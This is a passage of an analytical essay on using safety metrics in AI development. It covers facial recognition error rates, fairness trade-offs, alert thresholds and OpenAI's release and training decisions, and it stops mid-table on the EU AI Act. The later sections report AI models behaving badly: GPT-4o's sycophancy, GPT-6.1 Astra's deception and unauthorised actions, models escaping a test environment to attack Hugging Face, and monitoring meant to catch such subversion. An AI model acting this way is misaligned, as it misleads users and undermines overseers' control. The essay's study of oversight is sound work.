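In an appendix, Jatho and colleagues trace how this unsafe control action could lead to a loss. The development team defines success without considering social and ethical impacts, such as the effect of accusing an innocent person. An investigator then trusts the system's results too much, partly because the accompanying accuracy figures don't reveal its weaknesses. The system returns someone who closely resembles the suspect, and a court issues a warrant for that person. The losses include justice, opportunity and confidence in the justice system.

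The scenario assumes that better metrics would have made the investigator more cautious. They could have done so only if the investigator saw them, so the team needs a second requirement: the software shall show, with each result, how often searches of this database return the wrong person.

When a witness picks the same person from a photo lineup as facial recognition software did, the witness's choice is not independent evidence if the software selected that person for looking like the perpetrator. Even a cautious investigator may still trust it. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) names nine people whom American police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search and a witness's mistaken identification. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not described the culprit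 as pregnant.

Argueta and colleagues tested whether a larger database makes this mistake more likely. They gave 104 students six lineups each. Before each lineup, the student studied photographs of a "suspect" until they could sort them correctly from photographs of other people. The student then saw six faces one at a time. In most lineups the suspect was absent, and the researchers had inserted the closest lookalike a face recognition model could find among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The other five faces stayed the same.

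| Photographs searched | Students who picked the lookalike | Students who correctly picked nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 57% |
| 24,000 | 20% | 38% |

The largest database more than doubled the rate at which students picked the lookalike. Argueta and colleagues also report that it made students more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Confidence was significantly higher than with the 5,000-photograph database but not the 500-photograph one, and the ratings also included students who had picked one of the other five faces. The result for the largest database came from only six suspects, all Black men, and the students studied the faces for longer than many witnesses can. The size of the effect in real cases is therefore uncertain, although police databases are often thousands of times larger.

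A more accurate algorithm would not necessarily help. Argueta and colleagues cite earlier research by Clothier and others in which newer, more accurate software made human examiners' work harder because its wrong candidates looked more like the right one. A team that measured only the software would record an improvement. It would have to measure how often people choose the wrong candidate after seeing the software's results to notice the problem.

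Other controls could interrupt the same scenario. For instance, a 2026 law in Indiana forbids police from holding a lineup for a suspect identified by facial recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

### How an accuracy figure hides false matches

A developer may report that its face recognition software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. That figure is realistic, as Grother's slides on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chart how often algorithms miss a true match at that false match rate. But a search of a police database involves one comparison for every photograph in it.

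If f is the false match rate per comparison and N is the number of photographs of other people, each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N avoid one with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the same formula. With f at one in a million, the results are as follows.

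| Photographs in the database | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The second column is f × N, the average number of false matches per search. It is close to the chance of at least one false match only when it is small. With one million photographs, the average is one, but about 37% of searches produce none and some produce several. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% in a database of that size, the team would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million.

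Police often hold several photographs of the same person, so the comparisons are not fully independent. If the million photographs were five nearly identical pictures of each of 200,000 people, false matches would come in groups of five. The average would still be one false match per search, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 18%. NIST also warns that the formula doesn't apply to a significant minority of algorithms, some of which keep the rate of false positives constant as the database grows. A team should use the formula to decide what to worry about, then test full searches on a database of realistic size.

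An average over all searches can also hide a large difference between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated the software behind the British database. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the false positive identification rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. This rate is the share of searches that return a wrong person when the right one is not in the database. Suppose 80% of such searches concerned white people, 10% Black people and 10% Asian people. The average rate would be about 1%, so a developer could report that the system was right 99% of the time, even though it wrongly returned somebody about 137 times as often for Black people as for white people.

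Jatho and colleagues make a similar point about a company that claimed more than 99% accuracy for every demographic group. Accuracies of 99.9% for one group and 99.1% for another would both satisfy that claim, but the second group's error rate would be nine times the first's.

The difference between groups also depends on who is in the database. Suppose the false match rate is one in 10 million within group A and five in 10 million within group B, and that members of different groups never match. With 800,000 photographs of group A and 200,000 of group B, a search for someone in group A produces 0.08 false matches on average, and a search for someone in group B produces 0.1. These averages are close, but if the police add another 200,000 photographs of group B, its average doubles to 0.2 even though the software is the same. NIST adds that the number of people harmed in each group also depends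 on how often police search for members of that group. The developers can measure the false match rates, but only the police can supply the number of photographs and searches for each group.

### What a threshold exchanges

Raising the threshold for a similarity score reduces false matches and increases misses, as the software company Innovatrics confirms in its documentation. Jatho and colleagues' table shows the reverse effect. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a team tests two similarity thresholds on 1,000 searches, and the perpetrator is in the database in half of them.

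| Threshold | False matches | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 | 92.5% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 100 | 89.5% |

The higher threshold prevents 45 false matches and causes 75 more misses. It is the better choice if a false match is at least about 1.7 times as bad as a miss (75 / 45). A team that picks the more accurate option will choose the lower threshold, 0.6, because accuracy counts both errors equally. Counting them equally is also a judgement about what matters, though the team may never have discussed it.

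Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of getting fewer "investigative leads". DESIblitz, citing The Guardian, reports that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56% to 14%.

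A count of leads includes those that point to innocent people. The fall from 56% to 14% shows that the higher threshold had a large effect on police work, but not how many of the lost leads were correct. If nearly all were correct, the police gave up a lot of useful evidence for fairness. If many were wrong, the higher threshold also saved the police time. To choose between the thresholds, the police chiefs needed to know how many leads had identified the right person at each one, separately for each demographic group.

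The case also limits the argument about feedback, because it shows that metrics can inform a decision without determining it. The police chiefs had measured the bias and knew how to reduce it, but they gave priority to another measure. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. If it had known in 2024, it could have questioned the reversal. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which tests show police can use without statistically significant bias.

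### Why a team must choose between measures of fairness

Adding a fairness metric does not remove the need for judgement, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Consider a score that courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Four quantities describe how it performs for a group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of defendants who will miss court.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged defendants who will miss court. (It is another name for precision.)
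- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who will miss court whom the score does not flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who will attend whom the score wrongly flags.

In a group of n people, the score correctly flags n × p × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the n × (1 − p) people who will attend gives

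FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless both are zero. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 0.7, and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss court | 300 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 103 | 171 |
| False positive rate | 103 / 700 = 15% | 171 / 500 = 34% |

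The score's developers could truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, even though defendants in group B who would have attended are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as their counterparts in group A.

The team can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If it lowers group B's rate to 15% and keeps the false negative rate at 20%, the positive predictive value (PPV) in group B rises to about 84%, so a flag no longer implies the same probability of non-attendance in the two groups. If it keeps PPV at 70%, the score misses about 66% of the people in group B who will not attend. More training data cannot remove the conflict, though a better model can reduce all the errors.

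As with the drug score, the harm of a wrong flag depends on what people do with it, so the use helps to determine which measure matters most. If courts detain flagged defendants, the false positive rate deserves most attention. The false negative rate matters more if courts offer flagged defendants a free ride to the hearing, because the people harmed are those who needed a ride and didn't get one. The analyst still has to choose the measure, but STPA's list of losses helps to explain the choice.

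Rismani and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb that the rate of favourable outcomes in a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate in the most advantaged group. If the court releases everyone the score doesn't flag, it releases 657 people in group A and 429 in group B. The ratio is 65%, so the score fails the rule even though its PPV and FNR are equal across the two groups.

The base rates also depend on people's circumstances, which can change. People in group B may miss court more often because they live further away or cannot take time off work. Reminders and transport might narrow the gap in missed court dates, which no change to the score could do.

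### When a measure becomes a target

Critics can object that a social metric will stop working once a team has to meet it. Jatho and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and apply it mainly to the people who use a system. For example, doctors whose ratings depend on their patients' drug scores may refuse patients with high scores. The doctors' ratings then improve, but those patients lose their care.

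Developers can also meet a fairness requirement without making anyone better off. Using the British figures, a team that must give every group the same false positive rate could raise the rate for white people from 0.04% to 5.5%. The gap with Black people would disappear, but many more innocent people would appear in search results. A requirement to close the gap therefore also needs a fixed limit on each group's error rate.

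Harm can even improve a metric. If patients turn to street drugs after a refusal and their later records count as proof that they were high-risk, the drug score will seem to have predicted an outcome that it helped cause. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-term effects of machine learning systems, assumes that patients with higher scores make more hospital visits. Because it assumes this kind of effect, it cannot show how often the problem occurs.

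Goodhart's law applies at least as strongly to the metrics that teams already use. If a team drops its social metrics because people might manipulate them, accuracy becomes the only target. A better response is to use several metrics that are hard to manipulate at the same time, and to have someone outside the team check a sample of real cases. In the drug example, a state could track both the average score of each doctor's patients and the number of patients each doctor turns away. A doctor who improved the average by refusing patients would increase the number turned away.

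### Whether the measures capture social concepts

A metric is valid if it captures the concept people care about, and reliable if repeated measurements give similar results. Many social metrics have not been shown to be either. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers, all meant to assess whether AI systems follow ethical principles. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Most assessed the model or its output, and few covered how people, data and software affect one another.

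Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) had an explicit criterion, and few of the papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate. One criterion was that good explanations should be "sparse", which doesn't specify how much detail is too much. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to harm users experienced. This is a serious gap for the argument about feedback, which depends on a team being able to reduce harm by improving the measurement.

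Measuring trust can mislead a team about a system's ethical impact. Suppose investigators rate their trust in a facial recognition system on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rises from 4 to 6. If the software is no more accurate than before, the rise may be a sign of unjustified confidence, one of the hazards in the study. A team that counts trust as an ethical success would still record it as an improvement. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell which hazards such self-reported measures indicate.

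In a more useful test, investigators would review some results that contain the right person and some that do not, and the team would record how often they accept a candidate in each case. If a new screen design raised acceptance of correct candidates from 70% to 80% but acceptance of wrong ones from 10% to 30%, the team would know the design had made investigators too trusting. Rismani and colleagues list acceptance rates among the existing measures of how a system influences people, so the team would not need to invent a measure.

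The review searched for papers published up to August 2023, so it misses newer measures, and it covers what researchers proposed, not what companies use. The lead author did most of the classification, which involved judgement. But these limits probably don't explain why the review found no measures traced to harm people had experienced. A careful team should treat a published metric as a candidate and check it against what happens to people in its own system.

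Poor validity is a reason to improve a metric or give it less weight, but rarely a reason to measure nothing. A team can look for other evidence if it knows its fairness measure is rough, but without any measure it will usually act on the unchecked assumption that the groups are treated equally.

### Harms that resist counting

Some losses have no obvious unit of measurement. Jatho and colleagues list the perception of living under surveillance as a loss to society, but a team cannot observe that perception by comparing photographs. Among the 791 measures, Rismani and colleagues found few for dignity or solidarity, and none for violence that technology makes easier or for cultural, political or socio-economic harm to society.

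Other harms can be counted in principle, but the records are incomplete. A wrongful arrest usually becomes known only if the charges are dropped and someone learns that facial recognition was involved and makes it public. Nobody can tell from the nine known cases how many wrongful arrests there have been, or how many arrests after facial recognition were correct. If a developer's metric is the number of reported wrongful arrests, a police force that reports none will get a perfect score.

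STPA requires feedback, but the feedback doesn't have to be a number. A team worried about surveillance could interview people who live where police use the system and ask whether they now avoid protests or places of worship. It could also limit how the system is used without measuring the harm. For example, the constraint "police shall not search for people because they attended a protest" requires a log of the reason for each search and someone to read it, but the team doesn't have to measure fear. A team that insisted on a number might choose something easy to count, such as complaints, and mistake a frightened neighbourhood's silence for contentment.

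Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly collect such evidence. In studies published from 2023 onwards, practitioners described keeping databases of problems that users report, and user researchers had begun to take part in fairness testing. "Success metrics" is therefore too narrow a name for the control action. "Decide what evidence of social and ethical harm the team will collect, and what it will do in response" would also cover interviews and incident reports.

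### Metrics as cover

A company can also publish a fairness metric to protect itself while changing nothing. Deng and colleagues found that organisations in finance, recruitment and healthcare often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it. More recent studies describe fairness testing as routine in many companies, and some practitioners' own performance targets now include good documentation. But practitioners also worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise. These findings are compatible, since a company can run a test every month and ignore the result.

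Most of the evidence on either side comes from what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. It can show that companies test more than they used to, but not that the testing has reduced harm.

Jatho and colleagues answer the objection in their notes: "A metric does not constitute an assurance argument." An assurance argument is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A metric can serve as one piece of that evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its software will not cause wrongful arrests and cites a false match rate of one in a million. The claim also depends on several other conditions:

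- The police database is small enough for that rate to produce few false matches per search.
- Investigators do not loosen the recommended threshold.
- Police look for independent evidence before they show a witness the candidate's photograph.
- The developer learns about mistaken arrests and can correct the system.

The metric can be accurate even if any of these conditions fails. According to Argueta and colleagues, the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that size would produce an average of 49 false matches.

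A good prediction may also fail to produce a good outcome. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot study in which randomly selected caseworkers could see which employment programme a tool recommended for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so better recommendations would have made little difference. An outside evaluation of Epic's widely used sepsis model found that it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. So many alerts can make staff less attentive, which a team would not discover by testing the model on past records. The team would have to measure how many alerts each nurse receives, how many the nurse acts on, and whether the patients recover.

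## Using the metrics to decide on release, monitoring and correction

A metric has no effect until someone uses it to make a decision. A hospital that found its nurses ignoring most sepsis alerts, for example, would still have to decide whether to change the alerts, hire more nurses or switch the system off. Jatho and colleagues analyse such decisions in the third loop of their facial recognition study, which covers deployment, observation and audit. The table below summarises the loop's five control actions and shows how many of the study's 21 hazards are linked to omitting each one. The dash marks an entry left empty in the study.

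| Decision | If the team omits it | If the team gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance (how much harm to accept) | No limit exists that could trigger action (15) | Too high: almost the same hazards. Too low: false matches and misses |
| Go/no-go criteria (the conditions for release) | Release does not depend on any tested condition (6) | – |
| Database and model updates | Photographs go stale and new adults are missing (8) | Tampered and mislabelled photographs come in, especially if updates are too frequent |
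| Monitoring of social and ethical metrics | Nobody notices when performance changes (6) | Too rare: the same hazards |
| Thresholds for alerts and correction | Nobody acts when the risk passes its limit (6) | Too low: alarm fatigue. Too high: the same hazards as omission |

Risk tolerance affects the most hazards because the criteria and alerts depend on it. Jatho and colleagues do not explain why too low a tolerance would cause errors of both kinds. A likely reason is that, when the team sets the match threshold, a very low limit on one kind of error forces it to accept more of the other.

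The entry for go/no-go criteria covers only the case where a team sets none, but a team can also set them too late or make them too lenient. A team that has already seen the results can choose a limit that the system passes, so the team should write down the limit, and who may change it, before the test.

Alarm fatigue sets in when people receive so many false alarms that they stop responding to real ones. Jatho and colleagues do not link it to particular hazards, but its effect is much the same as having no alert.

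The loop has no control action for releasing or withdrawing the system, although the criteria and alerts exist to inform those two decisions. An analyst should add both actions. Using STPA's categories, the team would then ask what happens if it withdraws the system too late, or withdraws it when investigators have no other way to do the work.

### One metric from definition to correction

In this invented example, a developer wants to know how often a search returns an innocent person. This is hard to measure from real searches, because the police often don't know who the perpetrator is. So each week the team draws 500 photographs at random from each of four demographic groups in a large pool of volunteers, none of whom is in the police database. Any person the system returns for these photographs is a false match.

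| Element | The team's choice |
|---|---|
| Loss and hazard | Wrongful arrest, through a false match |
| Metric | Share of test searches in each group that return anybody |
| Release limit | 1% in every group |
| Trigger | Nine or more false matches in one group's weekly test, and again in a repeat test the next day |
| Owner | The head of operations, who can act without anyone's approval |
| Corrective action | Tighten the match threshold that day, suspend searches if misses then exceed their own limit, and tell the police which recent results to recheck |
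| Condition for resuming | Every group passes the release test again |

The trigger is higher than the release limit because of chance. If the true rate is r, the probability of at least k false matches in 500 independent searches is

P = Σ C(500, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(500 − j), summed from j = k to 500

where C(500, j) is the number of ways to choose j searches out of 500. At a true rate of 1%, a test produces five false matches on average, but 38% of tests produce six or more. With four groups and 52 weeks, the team runs 208 tests a year. The table shows what different triggers would do.

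| Trigger | False alarms a year if every group is at 1% | Average weeks to notice that one group has risen to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 80 | 1.1 |
| 9 or more | 14 | 1.5 |
| 12 or more | 1 | 3.3 |
| 9 or more, confirmed by a repeat test | 1 | 2.2 |

An alarm at six would sound more than once a week when nothing was wrong, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. An alarm at 12 would rarely be false but would leave people exposed for longer. The repeat test gives about as few false alarms as an alarm at 12 and detects the problem a week sooner, but it requires roughly 14 extra tests a year.

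The choice of owner also matters, because a sales manager who loses a bonus when searches stop would have a reason to wait for another week's data.

### Why OpenAI released and withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the updated model endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days of the release and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

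The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

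Before the release, OpenAI had the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions | Generally good results |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it |
| Safety evaluations that could block a launch | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
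| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its written description of how models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a launch had to pass. The metrics were good but testers had doubts, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later said was "the wrong call".

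The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to get approval by flattering people would tend to do well in those tests.

A small test can also miss rare but serious harm. Suppose 10,000 people (an invented number) tried an update and none was seriously harmed. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no case is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. In its first account, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At 3 in 10,000, 150,000 of them would be seriously harmed. A test can also miss harm because nobody recognises it, and a user whom the chatbot encourages in a bad decision may well give it a thumbs-up.

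OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. According to the company, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and late that night staff changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither account mentions a preset limit that triggered the withdrawal.

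OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That alone would protect users less, since a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that supports a harmful belief.

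### The GPT-4o case as a control problem

OpenAI did not describe the case in STPA terms, so this is an interpretation. The people who approve launches are the controller, and releasing an update is the control action. An analyst could write the unsafe control action as "OpenAI releases the update when the model endorses users' harmful impulses, which leads to people relying on dangerous advice." OpenAI's accounts suggest three causes, and the company announced a change for each.

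| Cause in STPA terms | What happened | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | No release test measured sycophancy | Add such tests |
| Misinterpreted feedback | OpenAI treated users' approval as a reason to launch | Question metrics that conflict with hands-on testing |
| Flawed control algorithm | Good numbers outweighed the testers' doubts | Let behaviour problems block a launch without a precise measure |

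A sycophancy test can detect only sycophancy. The change to the decision procedure matters more for the next problem that nobody has thought to measure, because testers may notice that problem before anyone has a metric for it.

This reading benefits from hindsight and relies on OpenAI's account of its own mistake. OpenAI does not say how many testers objected or how strongly. Launching would have been easier to defend if one tester in 50 had a vague doubt than if half of them did.

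Releasing a system to fewer people at first limits the harm when the metrics are incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that some staff used internally. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not covered, so the company paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Correcting the evaluations as well as the model gave OpenAI a better chance of catching the same failures next time.

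### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex because of measurements of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe.

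According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. This improvement may be connected to the unauthorised actions, because a model that keeps trying when a task is hard may also keep trying when a restriction blocks it. A team that measured only completed tasks could have counted some of the unauthorised actions as successes.

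The decision was the opposite of the one on GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a product its users liked. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so commercial and safety reasons may have favored the same decision. The press reports give no scores and no value for the "bar", so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set it before the tests.

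OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base model. If the team keeps retraining until a version passes, an unsafe version may pass by luck. Suppose each unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing a test this way. If the team tries five, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The team should therefore reserve some tests for the final decision and record how many versions failed before one passed.

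### Whether a training run should continue

AI agents that can use the internet while they train can harm people before release, whereas a facial recognition model usually exposes people to harm only once it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so a go/no-go decision at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

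On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an assurance argument of the kind that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

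Under this proposal, somebody has to justify the decision to start or continue a training run. This decision fits STPA's category for actions that stop too soon or continue too long. A safe run can later become unsafe because the model has become more capable or somebody has found a weakness in the barrier around it.

OpenAI's guidelines use several measurements to decide whether training can continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should check whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. A high-priority alert should reach a person on call and pause the run automatically. The Chinese-language report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says the run pauses if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. It also describes a "dissent report", in which another staff member looks for flaws in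 the safety case and the training team has to respond.

An incident eight days earlier had shown why an alert alone isn't enough. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training, a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, reached a public chatbot even though it should have had no internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

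OpenAI already had a stricter rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that teams were expected to pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The feedback worked, but if the rule covered this run, the control action came roughly two hours late. An automatic pause removes that delay but makes each false alarm more disruptive, and engineers who lose days of training to false alarms will want to make the monitor less sensitive.

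The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi argues that an attempt at misconduct should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would make the metric more useful, because a team that counts only successful escapes would overlook a model that tried to escape ten times and failed.

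By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also says frontier models should be trained without live internet access. Restricting access is a stronger control than an alert because it limits what the model can do before anybody notices a problem.

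Four outside organisations have also begun to assess OpenAI's safeguards. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, plans to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

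### Who may overrule a metric

A metric can be wrong, so somebody needs the authority to override it. When testers stop a launch despite good numbers, the company loses time, but when a manager launches despite bad numbers, other people may get hurt. Launching despite bad numbers should therefore require more people to agree, including somebody who does not gain from the launch.

OpenAI's rules divide this authority in different ways. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Under the September guidelines for training runs, as 卜 describes them, a senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto.

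Three vetoes offer less protection than they appear to if all three reviewers rely on the same safety case. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the safety case omits the flaw and none of them looks elsewhere, they will probably all miss it. The dissent report helps because it can include evidence that the training team did not select. Vetoes can also block safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of safe runs, independently of the others, the three together will block about 27%.

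Anyone who overrules a metric should record the reason and tell someone who can object. If British police chiefs had been required to do this, the data protection regulator would have learned at the time that they had returned to a looser match threshold.

Staff also need to feel free to object to a launch. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI said the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle that dispute from the public statements. But if employees believe that speaking up is risky, managers may hear fewer doubts, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

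### When product measures conflict with harm measures

Companies measure engagement, revenue and delivery dates continuously, but harm often takes longer to appear and affects people who do not report it. In the GPT-4o case, users' approval conflicted with a concern about their welfare that was harder to measure, and OpenAI gave more weight to approval.

Release dates can have the same effect. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no further security measures followed. Frenkel and colleagues saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence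 than recollection alone, but it does not show that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attack.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, said that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson was well placed to see the process, but his is one person's judgement, and he was describing a culture rather than a particular decision.

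These cases document conflicts with user approval and schedules, but they do not show anyone at OpenAI comparing a revenue figure with an estimate of harm. Safety measures do directly require computing and time, however. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, and that stricter security significantly delayed research.

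How a team combines the measures can decide the outcome in advance. Suppose it scores each update as

S = B − 2H

where B is the gain in engagement and H is the increase in harm, both in invented points. An update with B = 8 and H = 3 scores 2, so the team releases it. At B = 20, the team would accept anything up to H = 10. A weighted sum lets enough engagement compensate for any amount of harm. If the team instead requires H to be at most 1 and compares engagement only among the updates that pass, it rejects both.

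A fixed limit suits an unsafe control action better because the constraint prohibits the action, however popular the result. But a limit works only for harm that somebody measures. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so H would have been missing from the calculation, and the update would have passed under either rule.

A company that keeps to such a limit alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company statement, says OpenAI has proposed common rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify at what level the check would apply or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

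## What laws and standards require of these decisions

A law can reduce that disadvantage because it also binds a company's competitors. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and some of its rules apply to decisions a team makes long before it has a finished model. Most of these rules bind the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and supplies it under its own name. Organisations that use the system, such as police forces and employers, are called deployers and have separate duties.

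Articles 9 and 10 of the Act matter most for development decisions, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including biometric identification, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. An image model that artists use for storyboards would normally not be high-risk.

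The table below matches development decisions to the European Commission's consolidated texts of *Article 9* and *Article 10*, and to its *Annex IV*, which lists the technical documentation a provider must prepare.

| Decision | What the provider must do | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | State the intended purpose and identify the foreseeable risks of using the system for it | Annex IV(1), Article 9(2) |
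| Target variable | Formulate assumptions about what the data measure and represent | Article 10(2)(d) |
| Objective function | Record what the system optimises for | Annex IV(2) |
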